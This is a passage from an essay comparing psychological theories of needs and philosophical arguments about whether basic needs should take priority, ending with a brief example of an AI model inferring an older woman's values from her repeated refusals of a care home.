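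Some of these results depend on very few people. Ding and Kuvaas removed up to 1% of a sample as outliers when doing so changed an effect size by a fifth or more, though they also published the original figures. Keeping three German employees in the sample lowers the effect of competence on enjoyment of work from 0.21 to 0.03, which could easily be chance. In the British and American sample, restoring one person lowers the effect of autonomy on life satisfaction from 0.08 to zero. Ding and Kuvaas defend the removals by arguing that a claim of necessity in social science allows a few exceptions. The three Germans may have misread a question, but people who enjoy their work enormously while feeling incompetent at it are the ones who would refute the claim, so dropping them makes the test much easier to pass. The results better support the claim that almost everyone who greatly enjoys their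 work feels competent at it than the claim that everyone does.

*The bare necessities* reports different results from three other samples: 494 British and American workers, 604 employees of two Norwegian organisations, and 299 Norwegian dental hygienists, 167 of whom answered again six months later. Olafsen and Marescaux counted a need as necessary only if two ways of drawing the ceiling line both gave an effect above 0.1 that was unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, satisfied autonomy was necessary for three of seven measures of well-being, competence for two and relatedness for one. The most consistent result was for frustration, since on six of the seven measures people reached high well-being only if they did not feel like failures at work. Fewer requirements showed up among the Norwegians, possibly because most had their needs well satisfied. The analysis cannot show what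 happens to people with little autonomy if the sample includes hardly any of them.

By contrast, *Are self-determination theory's basic psychological needs necessary for employee well-being?* (2025) reports that all three needs were necessary for five measures of well-being in American, British and Chinese samples of about 350 people each. Power and status, which the researchers tested in Britain, were generally not necessary. The Chinese sample is useful because the theory holds that the needs are universal, and most other evidence from this method comes from Europe and the United States.

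These findings don't conflict with the evidence that needs contribute separately. Regression doesn't show that plenty of companionship can take a person with no autonomy to the top of the scale, and Ding and Kuvaas accept that other factors can compensate for a low level of a need below the ceiling line. A worker with little autonomy may be happier for having good colleagues and still never be among the most engaged people in the firm.

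A purely additive model also predicts an empty corner. Suppose a person's well-being is the average of her autonomy, competence and relatedness, each scored from 1 to 7. Someone with the lowest possible autonomy can then have a well-being of at most (1 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 5. The resulting empty corner takes up a sixth of the chart, so d is 0.17, well within the range that researchers have reported. Necessary-condition analysis would therefore classify all three needs as necessary, even though they compensate for one another point for point in this model. Shuffling the data would not reveal the problem, because it only rules out that need and well-being are unrelated.

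The minimum levels in the British and American sample of Olafsen and Marescaux resemble those in the averaging model. To reach an engagement of 6 out of 7, workers needed only 2.75 for autonomy and 3 for competence, but to reach 7 they needed 6.75 and 7. In the averaging model, the minimum for each need is 4 for a well-being of 6, and 7 for a well-being of 7. The result for power and status might show that the method detects more than ordinary correlation, provided that power and status are about as closely related to well-being as the three needs are. The needs with stronger correlations are not always the necessary ones. Among the British and American workers, relatedness correlated strongly with a sense of purpose and growth at work but was not necessary for it, while among the Norwegian employees, a need with a much weaker correlation with life satisfaction was necessary for it.

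A better test would look at people who score very low on one need and high on the other two. If they did about as well as their average score predicts, the high scores would be making up for the low one. If they did much worse, the high scores would not be fully making up for it. Neither result would put the three needs in an order.

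## Theories of motivation with a different structure

Later psychologists replaced Maslow's hierarchy with shorter hierarchies, hierarchies with overlapping levels, unordered lists, and a circular arrangement. Some of these theories list what moves people to act, others what people need to avoid harm, and others what people think is worth pursuing, so two lists of different lengths can both be correct.

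### Revised ladders

Clayton Alderfer made the smallest change to Maslow's hierarchy. In 1969 he sorted Maslow's needs into three groups: existence (the physiological and safety needs), relatedness (love and the part of esteem that depends on other people's opinions) and growth (self-respect and self-actualization). Alderfer agreed that people put more effort into a higher group once they have satisfied a lower one. He added that people whose higher needs are frustrated put more effort into a lower group, even if they had already satisfied it.

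This changes what an observer can infer from behaviour. Suppose an engineer loses the interesting part of her job and starts going out with friends four nights a week. On Maslow's theory, she probably lacked company. On Alderfer's, she may have had plenty, and she would go out less if her work improved. But a theory that allows people to move up and down the hierarchy of needs can explain almost any change in behaviour after the fact, so a fair test has to measure her frustration before she changes her habits.

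In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) proposed a larger revision. They argue that Maslow conflated three questions about a motive: what it evolved to do, when in life it appears, and what triggers it now. The answers are compatible. For example, a mammal nurses her young because nursing helped her ancestors' offspring survive, because pregnancy changed her hormones, and because the infant has started to suckle.

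Maslow placed sexual desire among the physiological needs, next to hunger. Kenrick and his colleagues placed it higher because it does not become active until adolescence and adults often suppress it to protect their reputations. Their pyramid runs from immediate physiological needs through self-protection, affiliation and status to finding a mate, keeping a mate and, at the top, parenting. This is roughly the order in which the motives first appear in a person's life. The levels overlap because later motives join earlier ones without replacing them.

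What a person wants at a given moment depends largely on her surroundings. In an example from Kenrick and colleagues, someone having lunch with her boss finds a scorpion on her leg and stops thinking about food or status. If it is only an ant, and the boss has just mentioned a promotion, she will probably ignore it. People also differ in how easily a motive is triggered. In experiments they cite, darkness made people, mainly those who already worried about threats from others, more likely to see members of other ethnic groups as dangerous. The order in which a person's motives developed would therefore be a poor guide to what she wants at a particular time.

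The most disputed change was the removal of self-actualization. Kenrick and his co-authors doubt that it has an evolutionary function of its own. Creative work can bring status and partners, as it did for Picasso and Duke Ellington, so they place self-actualization mostly under those two motives. They do not claim that artists consciously want either. Peterson and Park (2010), in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, replied that removing it may be premature. Kesebir, Graham and Oishi (2010), in *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered*, objected that the revised theory bypasses the human uniqueness Maslow wanted to capture and neglects culture's power to shape motives.

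In *Pyramid Power* (Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues, 2010), the pyramid's creators answered that a fundamental need must have affected reproduction over a long stretch of human evolution and must matter to people everywhere. They think self-actualization meets neither condition, and suspect it appeals mainly to people in individualistic Western societies. They give the search for meaning no level of its own because they think it helps people satisfy every other need. They accept that the order of needs varies with sex, age, culture and circumstances, but keep a default order in which immediate physiological needs usually come first.

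The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less useful for finding out what a person values. Schaller and colleagues concede that people may feel a desire for self-actualization or an afterlife more strongly than a desire for status. A poet might keep her poems in a drawer. Even if the human urge to write evolved because it brought status, she may not want readers, and a friend who sent the poems to a publisher might upset her.

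### Needs without an order

Self-determination theory has no ladder. Its three needs, for autonomy, competence and relatedness, all matter at once. The list is short because the criteria for adding to it are strict. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, give five basic criteria:

- The need is psychological, so hunger and sleep do not qualify.
- Satisfying it contributes to well-being, and frustrating it leads to harm.
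- It is an evolved part of human nature.
- It is distinct from the other needs and does not arise only when one of them is frustrated.
- It matters for everyone, whatever their culture or personality and however strongly they want it.

Four further criteria follow from these. A basic need should affect many areas of life, show up in specific experiences that ordinary language has words for, lead people to look for ways to satisfy it, and help explain why some social settings are better for people than others.

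The fifth criterion implies that someone who says he doesn't want friends should still do worse without them. The theory is therefore about needs, meaning things that people are harmed by lacking, whereas Kenrick's pyramid is mainly about motives. A need can also be a motive. *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements*, a 2009 paper reporting three studies, found that people who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness wanted more of it. But people who had more than enough did not want it less, which is hard to reconcile with Maslow's view that a satisfied need stops motivating. So someone who keeps seeking company may be lonely, or may already have many friends and enjoy them.

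The fourth criterion keeps security and power off the list. Vansteenkiste and colleagues regard a desire for security as a typical reaction to controlling, uncaring or overwhelming circumstances, and a desire for power as a possible sign that someone feels trapped. The Belgian lockdown survey fits this account of security badly, because insecurity predicted anxiety even after the researchers had accounted for all three psychological needs. A virus can surely frighten someone whose life is otherwise going well. A defender could reasonably reply that such fear concerns physical safety, which the first criterion excludes. But then a helper who used only these three needs would overlook much of what people need.

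*Future directions for self-determination theory* (Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan, 2025) discusses proposals to add novelty and doing good for others to the theory's three basic needs. Novelty seems to have benefits beyond those of the existing three, though perhaps only in some settings. Doing good for others also raises well-being, but people who lack the opportunity may not suffer for it. Martela and Ryan therefore called it an enhancement need rather than a basic need, which would cause harm if unmet.

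### A circle, a profile and a set of satisfiers

Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle that shows which ones are hard to pursue together. A ladder shows which of two needs comes first, and a flat list does not relate them at all. As Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) explain in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Schwartz began with biological needs, dealings between people and the demands of groups, and arrived at ten kinds of value, which he later divided into nineteen. Neighbouring values support each other and opposite ones conflict. Benevolence (care for the people close to one) is next to universalism (concern for everyone), and both are opposite power and achievement. Security, conformity and tradition are opposite self-direction and stimulation.

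If the ten values were evenly spaced around an idealised circle, 36 degrees apart, the correlation between two values would be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.81 for neighbours, 0.31 for values two places apart and −1 for opposites. Real correlations are much weaker, and some of the conflict comes from how the scores are calculated. Researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings to see how much she values each thing relative to the others. Her ten scores then add up to zero, so one can rise only if others fall. If the scores all vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if everyone answers at random. The evidence for the circle is therefore that opposite values conflict more than neighbouring ones, a pattern researchers have found in many countries. This pattern describes populations, though, and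 may not hold for an individual. An ambitious surgeon, for example, may see no conflict between achievement and care for others.

Steven Reiss's theory centres on differences between people. Using factor analysis of questionnaires, he identified sixteen basic desires, including curiosity, order, family, honour, status, vengeance, eating and tranquillity. Everyone has all sixteen, each at a strength characteristic of that person. On Reiss's theory, a woman who spends every weekend tidying may just like order more than most people do, and she will probably still like it in ten years. On a theory that ranks needs in a hierarchy, her tidying would suggest that something in her life feels unsafe.

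The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef separated needs from satisfiers, the things and activities that meet them. He listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these needs are the same in every culture and period, and that only the satisfiers change. Food, for example, is a satisfier of subsistence. One satisfier can meet several needs, as breastfeeding meets a baby's needs for subsistence, protection and affection. Another can meet one need at the expense of others, as when an overprotective family keeps a child safe but leaves her little freedom. Apart from putting subsistence first, Max-Neef rejected any hierarchy of needs.

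Distinguishing needs from the satisfiers that meet them prevents the common mistake of inferring that people with different ways of life have different needs. It also makes the claim that needs are universal very hard to refute, since a defender can attribute any difference between cultures to their satisfiers. To test the claim, researchers would have to say in advance which satisfiers meet which needs.

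### Which motives people put first

Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020), in *Family Matters*, asked 3,214 adults to rank ten social goals by importance in their current lives. The goals they most often put near the top were staying with a partner and caring for children or other relatives. They put finding a new partner near the bottom far more often than any other goal. The participants were far from typical. They were interested in life coaching, their average age was 47, and more than two thirds were women with a partner or children.

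The researchers therefore checked the result against questionnaires from 7,296 people in 27 countries, whose average age was 24. In every country, people scored higher on caring for family than on seeking a mate. The gap across the whole sample was about 1.6 standard deviations, according to figures the researchers corrected in 2021. Men scored only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than women on mate seeking. When the researchers pooled several samples, even single people scored about one standard deviation higher on family care than on mate seeking.

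Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) published a larger set of answers, from 15,915 people, in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. The first wave ran from 2016 to 2019 in 32 countries and probably includes many of the people in the 27-country sample, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The table gives some first-wave averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

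| Motive | All 32 countries | Senegal | Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 6.39 | 6.15 | 5.34 |
| Belonging to groups | 4.98 | 5.53 | 5.35 | 4.46 |
| Status | 4.60 | 5.81 | 3.76 | 4.06 |
| Self-protection | 4.59 | 5.48 | 4.37 | 4.55 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 5.05 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| Seeking a mate | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 | 4.18 |

Family care comes first in all four columns, but the rest of the order varies. Status is second in Senegal and fifth in Spain. People also differ within countries. The standard deviation for status in Spain was 1.28, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the Spanish participants cared more about status than the average person in the whole sample. A country's region only partly predicts its profile, and rich and poor countries did not form separate groups. Austria was closest to Germany, and Spain to Italy, but the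 United States resembled several Latin American countries more than it resembled Britain.

The averages may exaggerate the lead of family care, because some items are easier to agree with than others. One family item is "Caring for family members is important to me", which few people would deny. One mate-seeking item is about spending a lot of time thinking about ways to meet dating partners, and someone could badly want a partner without doing that. The ranking study avoids this problem by describing every goal in a similar short phrase, but its sample was mostly settled, middle-aged women. There is good evidence that most people put family ahead of finding a partner, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

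The second wave, conducted in 2020 during the pandemic, offers some support for the idea that circumstances trigger motives. The average for avoiding disease rose from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States and from 3.55 to 5.07 in Brazil, though it hardly changed in China or Spain. Across all countries, family care stayed almost the same, at 5.70. Different people answered in each wave, so some changes may reflect who took part.

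None of this tests whether hunger comes first, because the questionnaire covers only social motives. But Pick and colleagues also asked people in many countries whether they had enough food, enough water and a safe, reliable place to sleep. Anyone could use the published data to check whether people who lack these things care less about family or status, as Maslow's theory implies.

Ko and colleagues also describe a study of self-actualization in which 565 people said what they would be doing if they were fully realising their potential, and then how far their answers reflected each of seven motives. Status scored highest, as Kenrick's theory would suggest, but people saw little connection between their answers and finding a mate. However, the seven motives did not include curiosity or mastery, so someone who imagined finishing a novel may have rated status highest because nothing else on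 the list came closer.

### One act, six explanations

Suppose a woman who trained as a teacher now cleans offices abroad. She shares a room with three other people, often skips lunch, and sends half her wages to her mother and two children. Maslow would probably have called her an exception to his hierarchy. The other theories explain her behaviour more easily, and each suggests what she might do next. The predictions below are inferences from the theories, whose supporters might draw different ones.

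| Theory | What she is doing | What she might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Alderfer | Putting effort into relatedness because cleaning frustrates her need for growth | Send less once she finds work as a teacher |
| Kenrick and colleagues | Caring for her children and close kin | Send more after a call in which a child sounds upset |
| Self-determination theory | Either doing something she fully endorses or giving in to pressure | Keep sending money when nobody would blame her for stopping, but only if she endorses it |
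| Schwartz | Acting on benevolence at some cost to pleasure and achievement | Turn down a promotion that leaves no time to call home |
| Reiss | Following an unusually strong desire for family | Organise her life around her family even after they no longer need the money |
| Max-Neef | Using one satisfier for her family's subsistence and her own needs for affection and identity | Send less, without caring less, if her children come to live with her |

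All six explanations fit what she has done so far, so we can't tell from her bank records which are right. A teaching job would help to test Alderfer's, because it is the only one that gives an obvious reason for her to send less when she earns more. Several of the others could be true together. She may have an evolved tendency to care for her children, value doing so, and want it more than most people do.

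Self-determination theory distinguishes between endorsing a duty and giving in to pressure, which is the distinction that matters most to someone who wants to help the woman. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that people can begin to adopt a duty if they feel close to whoever asks it of them and capable of carrying it out, but that without autonomy they may do it only to please others or avoid guilt. If the woman endorses sending money to her family, she might welcome a cheaper way to transfer it. If she is giving in to pressure, she might prefer help telling them that she needs to keep more of her wages.

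### One need or two?

Food and safety are two of the five items on Maslow's list, but Alderfer's list combines them into one of three. A helper who weighted every item equally would therefore, for the same person, give food and safety 40% of the weight with Maslow's list and 33% with Alderfer's.

Theorists have never agreed on how many human motives there are. Talevich and colleagues found proposals ranging from five to more than fifty. They collected 161 motives from earlier work and built a tree from people's judgements of how similar these were. The tree had three broad groups at the top, which were meaning, communion and agency. These divided into nine, including family, health and mastery, and then into finer groups, making five levels in all. One can count three motives, nine or 161, depending on where one cuts the tree, and the method does not show which level is basic.

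Similarity judgements also show only how people think about motives. Someone may see physical safety and financial security as much the same and still be harmed by lacking one of them. The usual alternative is to ask people how important each motive is and apply factor analysis to their answers. When Wicker and his co-authors did this with 56 motives, the resulting groups did not bring together motives with similar meanings. Talevich and her co-authors argue that importance ratings instead reveal how people divide their limited effort. Religion and family might end up in one group because the same people care about both.

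A more basic limitation is that factor analysis can detect only what varies between people. If everyone rated water 7 out of 7, water would correlate with nothing and belong to no factor, though nobody can live without it. The results also depend on which motives people are asked about. An earlier version of the Talevich list, with 135 motives, left out almost everything that people try to avoid, such as rejection and anxiety. The longer list included them, and avoidance became one of the nine groups.

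Even a strong statistical result does not settle how many needs people have. Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, analysed answers from 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages to the most widely used questionnaire on autonomy, competence and relatedness. They found the same six factors across countries and languages, namely the satisfaction and the frustration of each need, though some questions worked somewhat differently. Self-determination theorists still count three needs, because their theory treats satisfaction and frustration as two experiences of one need. The questionnaire could not have revealed a fourth need, because it asks about only three.

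Experiments can do better than surveys by supplying one good while withholding another. Psychologists once thought that infants come to want their mothers because mothers bring food. Harry Harlow, who supervised Maslow's graduate work, raised monkeys with two artificial mothers, one soft and one made of wire. As Kenrick and colleagues recount, the monkeys preferred the soft one even when the wire one fed them. This is strong evidence that the desire for contact is separate from hunger, and simply observing well-fed monkeys could not have provided it.

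Nobody could ethically do this to people, but similar situations sometimes arise in ordinary life. Maslow grouped friendship with family love, while Kenrick and his co-authors separate them, partly because people accept one-sided giving between parent and child that would end most friendships. Suppose the woman abroad makes close friends but loses touch with her children. If the friends largely made up for the loss, that would be a reason to count one need. If she had all the company she wanted and still missed her children as badly as before, it would be better to count two.

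## Whether more basic needs should count for more

A charity with a small grant for a woman who cleans offices abroad could pay for the lunches she skips or for a flight home to see her children. The better choice depends on whether needs matter more than wants and whether some needs matter more than others.

### Why needs might come before wants

Harry Frankfurt, in *Necessity and desire*, first published in 1984, and David Wiggins, in "Claims of Need", gave two of the best-known defences of the moral importance of needs. A simplified argument that draws on both runs as follows:

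1. A person who lacks something she needs comes to harm.
2. She cannot escape the harm by changing her mind, because the need does not rest on a desire she is free to give up.
3. A person who lacks something she merely wants either comes to no harm or could avoid it by giving up the want.
4. Other things being equal, preventing harm matters more than providing a benefit.
5. So, other things being equal, meeting a need matters more than satisfying a want.

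Frankfurt is the main source of the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished needs that rest on a desire the person could drop, needs that rest on a desire she cannot get rid of, such as an addiction, and needs that don't depend on desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. He thought only the last two have special moral force. Wiggins also asked how serious the harm would be if a need went unmet, how soon someone must act to prevent it, whether the need could change, and whether something else would do instead. He called a need vital when the harm is serious, the need is fixed and there is hardly any substitute.

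The third step is the weakest. A woman who has worked on a novel for thirty years may be devastated if nobody publishes it, and she can't just decide to stop caring. Frankfurt could reply that her desire creates a real need because she can't get rid of it. But then the distinction between needs and wants no longer separates having food from having a novel published.

Frankfurt warned against giving every need priority over every desire, since it often makes sense for a person to sacrifice something she needs badly for something she only wants. *On human needs and moral appraisals* treats a need as creating a presumption that someone should meet it, but one that other considerations can defeat. It is therefore consistent to say that a person needs something and ought not to have it.

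Some philosophers doubt that need is the right idea to start from. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, argues that if needs matter because people come to harm without them, then harm is what matters fundamentally. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, argues that some needs do not depend on anyone's goals, since even a plant, which has no goals, can come to harm. Both could be right, because a need that does not depend on goals may still matter only because of the harm caused when it is unmet. If Fletcher is right, a helper should compare harms directly, and a frustrated want that ruins someone's life could outweigh a slight need.

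Saying that other people must meet the need is a further step. Wiggins tried to justify it by appealing to rights, and David Braybrooke by appealing to respect. *Justice and Needs* finds that neither attempt shows that justice requires meeting needs.

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it does not rank needs against one another. Food and friendship are both needs on most accounts, so putting food first requires the further premise that people come to more harm without food than without friends. This is plainly true of someone who has no food at all, but much less obvious for a woman who skips lunch and has not seen her children for two years.

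Philosophers' lists of needs do not supply the missing premise. Braybrooke listed what people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers, and he included companionship, education and recreation alongside food and water. Len Doyal and Ian Gough recognise two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because nobody can take part fully in any way of life without them. By autonomy they mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose, which is more elementary than the independence that Maslow put among the esteem needs. Still, a helper who followed them would have to protect a person's ability to make decisions from the start, rather than waiting until she was fed, safe and loved.

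### The man who would rather build a monument

T. M. Scanlon argued that a person can want one thing more than another yet have a weaker claim to other people's help in getting it. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. This is good evidence that he wants the monument more than proper meals. If claims on other people were as strong as the desires behind them, his neighbours would have more reason to help with the monument than to help him eat. Scanlon thought this clearly wrong. The neighbours may owe him help if he is going hungry but little or no help with his monument, however devout he is.

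Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's situations subjective if it uses only their own preferences, and objective otherwise. The subjective standard gives the wrong answer about urgency, meaning how strong a claim someone has, in the case of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. But Scanlon admits that the reasons for preferring an objective standard seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". A circle might arise if we say that food is more urgent than monuments because it matters more to a person's well-being. The man disagrees about his own well-being, and we may have no answer except to repeat that food is more urgent.

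One response is to define urgent interests as those that protect life and health. Wisniewski (2011), in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, doubts that this works, because every definition of health seems to contain a value judgement. If health means functioning that is statistically normal for some group, a heavy drinker's liver may be normal among heavy drinkers, so someone has to judge that heavy drinkers are the wrong comparison group. This is a problem for borderline cases, but less so for Scanlon's case, since no sensible choice of group would make starvation healthy. Wisniewski also concludes that living by one's own lights is an objective part of well-being, which would give the man's monument some weight.

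Scanlon's case is about claims on others, though people who cite it sometimes stretch it further. It does not show that the man is wrong to build the monument, that a friend who has offered him an afternoon's help should insist on cooking instead, or that food would do more for his life as a whole. Similarly, if the older woman choosing where to live is paying for herself, nobody else's claim competes with hers, and Scanlon's case gives an adviser no reason to put her safety ahead of her independence. But if her daughter would have to give up a job for her to stay in her own flat, how urgently she needs the flat becomes relevant, and wanting it very badly would not be enough.

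### Mill's inverted ladder

John Stuart Mill ranked goods in something like the opposite order. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that pleasures of the intellect, imagination and moral feeling are better in kind than bodily ones. His test was to ask people who know both. One pleasure is higher than another if nearly all of them would refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other, even though it brings more discontent. He thought hardly anyone would agree to become a contented animal or a contented fool.

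Mill was comparing pleasures and Maslow was comparing motives, so they do not directly contradict each other. Mill's judges were also presumably well fed, and Maslow expected well-fed people to underrate food. A philosopher dying of thirst would reasonably choose water over philosophy. But a helper who always attended to lower needs first could give people long, safe lives containing nothing that Mill's judges would think worth having, which is a serious objection to treating Maslow's hierarchy as a moral rule.

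James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) offers a way to keep part of both views. Griffin distinguished two ways in which one value might outrank another. In the stronger form, even the smallest amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. In the weaker form, *enough* of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. He suggested that fifty years of life with close relationships, understanding and accomplishment might be worth more than any number of years barely worth living. He can hold this without claiming that one more minute with a good book is worth a year of life.

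The milder relation can hold in both directions, depending on how much a person already has. Enough water to survive outranks any amount of poetry for someone who has neither. Once she has plenty to drink, a reasonable amount of love or poetry may outrank any further amount of water. Mill and Maslow could then both be right about the cases they had in mind, though neither order would hold in every case.

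### How strict can the priority be?

Suppose the older woman's adviser gives safety lexical priority, so that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in company or self-direction. The care home she is considering scores 9 for safety. A new home opens that scores 9.1 for safety but 0 for company and self-direction, because residents stay in their rooms and staff make every decision. The adviser would have to recommend the new home. Almost every choice affects her safety at least slightly, so her other needs would hardly ever influence the advice.

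A dead person can't enjoy company or freedom, so a defender might say that safety comes first. This is a good reason to keep someone alive, but it gives little reason to prefer a safety score of 9.1 to 9 when they are already about as safe as anyone their age.

The usual reply is that a basic need has priority only below a threshold, so once she is safe enough, her other needs count too. This deals with the locked room, but the adviser now has to decide where the threshold lies. Her flat scores 5 for safety, so she may stay there if the threshold is 5 but has to move if it is 6, even though she and the flat are the same in both cases.

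Roger Crisp met the same problem when he considered how a health service should divide its resources. He defended a weighted priority, in which a benefit counts for more when the person who receives it is needier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, enough minor headaches could then outweigh one person's kidney transplant. Crisp avoided this by setting aside trivial needs until the service has dealt with the serious ones. He admitted that the key question for his view is where to put the threshold.

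A threshold also does not solve the original problem for people below it. If priority there is strict, a health service might have to spend its whole budget on the sickest patients even when it can barely improve their condition. Likewise, someone whose safety is 2 might have to leave everyone she knows to raise it to 2.1. Priority below the threshold is more convincing if the gain must also be large enough to spare her a serious harm. But loneliness and confinement can also do serious harm, so priority would then depend mostly on how severe the harm is and much less on how basic the need is.

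### People who stop wanting what they lack

The people in the cases so far know what they are missing, but Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who have adjusted their desires to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call these adjusted desires adaptive preferences. Elster meant a process that people don't notice, and he did not object to someone deliberately training herself to want less.

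Mill similarly thought that many people turn to lower pleasures because they have no access to higher ones or can no longer enjoy them, and he denied that such people had really chosen between the two.

Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measures of welfare based on satisfaction. A person who has been poor all her life may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for more, so she would report being fairly content in a survey. Sen cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Almost half the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, whose position in society was much worse. The widows were very unlikely to have been healthier. Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had not thought of their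 situation as wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

When people have grown used to deprivation, their needs are a better guide to helping them than their preferences. Malnutrition harms a woman whether or not she minds it, and a doctor can detect it without asking her what she wants. A helper who relied on people's requests would give most to those who had learned to expect most. Maslow remarked that long deprivation can permanently lower a person's aspirations, which also implies that preferences can understate needs.

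But the same reasoning lets a helper override almost anybody. A nun who owns nothing and a widow who has given up hope may both say they are satisfied with very little. If every contented person who lacks something on the helper's list has an adaptive preference, nobody can show the list is wrong. Critics of needs-based policy make this charge of paternalism in general terms. Griffin gives the case of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. Exercise is arguably a need and the extension only something they want, yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment when the scholars know the facts, will live with the result, and think the extension would do more for them.

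Defenders of needs such as Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough want the people concerned to help decide what they need and how to meet it. A helper can also provide an option and leave the person free to refuse it. Sen and Nussbaum favour this approach, which focuses on capabilities, meaning what a person can do or be if she chooses. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could eat. On this view, the man with the monument has no complaint about food if he turned down a good dinner.

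However, choice is not always worth preserving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, engineers who bring clean water to a village have no reason to leave the polluted well open so that villagers can choose between the two. That seems right, but the well is a bad model for the older woman's flat, because she has reasons for wanting the flat and it isn't harmful in the way polluted water is.

Elster suggested a test that helps with cases in between. A preference that merely adapted to someone's circumstances should change back when her options improve, but one she formed by learning about the alternatives should survive. Suppose the older woman says that after ten years alone she no longer cares for company. Her adviser could arrange a month at her daughter's house and keep the flat ready for her. If she goes home and still prefers the flat, it would be hard to argue that she had only resigned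 herself to it. Suspecting that someone's preferences are adaptive is therefore a good reason to offer her more than she asks for, but a much weaker reason to take away what she has chosen, especially if she could not get it back.

The test can't be used for an irreversible operation, because nobody can try one out, and a month may be too short to undo lifelong habits. Some people will also refuse the offer because of the resignation that the helper wants to investigate.

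### How people divide firewood

Most people seem to think that some needs give stronger claims than others. In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked 100 German adults to imagine four people who needed firewood for the winter. The first would probably fall life-threateningly ill without it (survival). The second would feel unpleasantly cold, in a community that thought this incompatible with dignity (decency). The third needed wood to bring to the community centre, where everyone met (belonging), and the fourth used it to heat a studio where he made art in his spare time (autonomy).

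The 100 participants rated how much each person needed the wood, from 1 to 7. The averages were 6.83 for survival, 5.99 for decency, 4.05 for belonging and 3.30 for autonomy. Of the participants, 92 gave survival the top score. They disagreed far more about belonging and autonomy.

In a second experiment, 200 people divided 1,000 logs between two of these characters, enough to meet only one character's need in full. The table shows the average divisions implied by the researchers' regression estimates, rounded to the nearest ten logs.

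| Needs in competition | Logs for the first | Logs for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and decency | 580 | 420 |
| Survival and belonging | 690 | 310 |
| Survival and autonomy | 730 | 270 |
| Decency and belonging | 610 | 390 |
| Decency and autonomy | 670 | 330 |
| Belonging and autonomy | 520 | 480 |

The order is the same as in the ratings, but hardly anyone treated it as strict. Participants gave all the wood to the person with the more basic need, as strict priority would require, in only 80 of 2,400 decisions. On average they gave the artist more than a quarter even when the other person's life was at risk. They knew that nobody could predict how cold the winter would be, so they may have thought that 730 logs would probably be enough. They also cared who had chopped the wood. In half the decisions the person with the more basic need had chopped only 200 of the 1,000 logs, and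 this reduced the gap between survival and autonomy by about 135 logs.

Bauer and colleagues also asked whether the gaps add up. If people place all four needs on a single scale, the gap between survival and autonomy should equal the sum of the three smaller gaps between neighbouring needs. The researchers conclude that the decisions were broadly coherent, because most of the discrepancies could be due to chance. However, the discrepancies are not small. By the same estimates, the three smaller gaps add up to about 625 logs when both people had chopped equally, compared with a direct gap of about 530. When they had not chopped equally, the sum is about 240 and the direct gap about 400.

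These results are strong evidence that people put survival ahead of a hobby, but much weaker evidence about autonomy in general, because losing a heated studio for the winter is a mild loss of self-direction. If the fourth character had faced a winter locked in his house, people might have given him much higher priority. The researchers also mention an earlier study that systematically varied the kinds of need and found no effect on how people shared things out.

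In the survey by Montag and colleagues, people who ranked Maslow's needs by importance to themselves put belonging first on average. The contrast is weak evidence because the two groups answered different questions in different circumstances. But we would expect it if Scanlon is right that people judge a stranger's claim by something other than what they themselves care about most.

Agreement on an order of needs would not make it right. As Wisniewski argues, if most people in a society settle on a standard of urgency, someone who disagrees may have a prudent reason to go along with it, such as avoiding punishment. But she has no reason to think the standard correct unless the majority can support it with something besides their agreement. Deprivation can also produce agreement. In a society where most women had adapted to having little freedom, men and women might agree that freedom is a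 minor need.

Widespread agreement is better evidence when people have experienced what they are comparing and have reached their views independently. This is why Mill required his judges to have experience. The participants in Germany had read short descriptions of a cold hut and a cold studio, and probably few of them had ever come close to freezing to death. A public body might still have good reason to follow their ranking when it shares out fuel, because it spends other people's money and must be able to justify its decisions to them. The older woman's adviser has no such reason to apply that ranking to her.

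## What a value learner gets wrong if it assumes one order of needs

An assistant offers the older woman a place in the care home, which is safer than her flat but would leave her much less self-direction. She refuses. The assistant repeats the offer twice over the next year, and she refuses both times. Suppose the assistant is considering whether safety or self-direction decides her choices. If safety does, she would refuse each offer with probability 0.05, perhaps through carelessness. If self-direction does, she would refuse each offer with probability 0.8. The assistant's designers trusted Maslow's order, so it started out 99% sure that safety decides.

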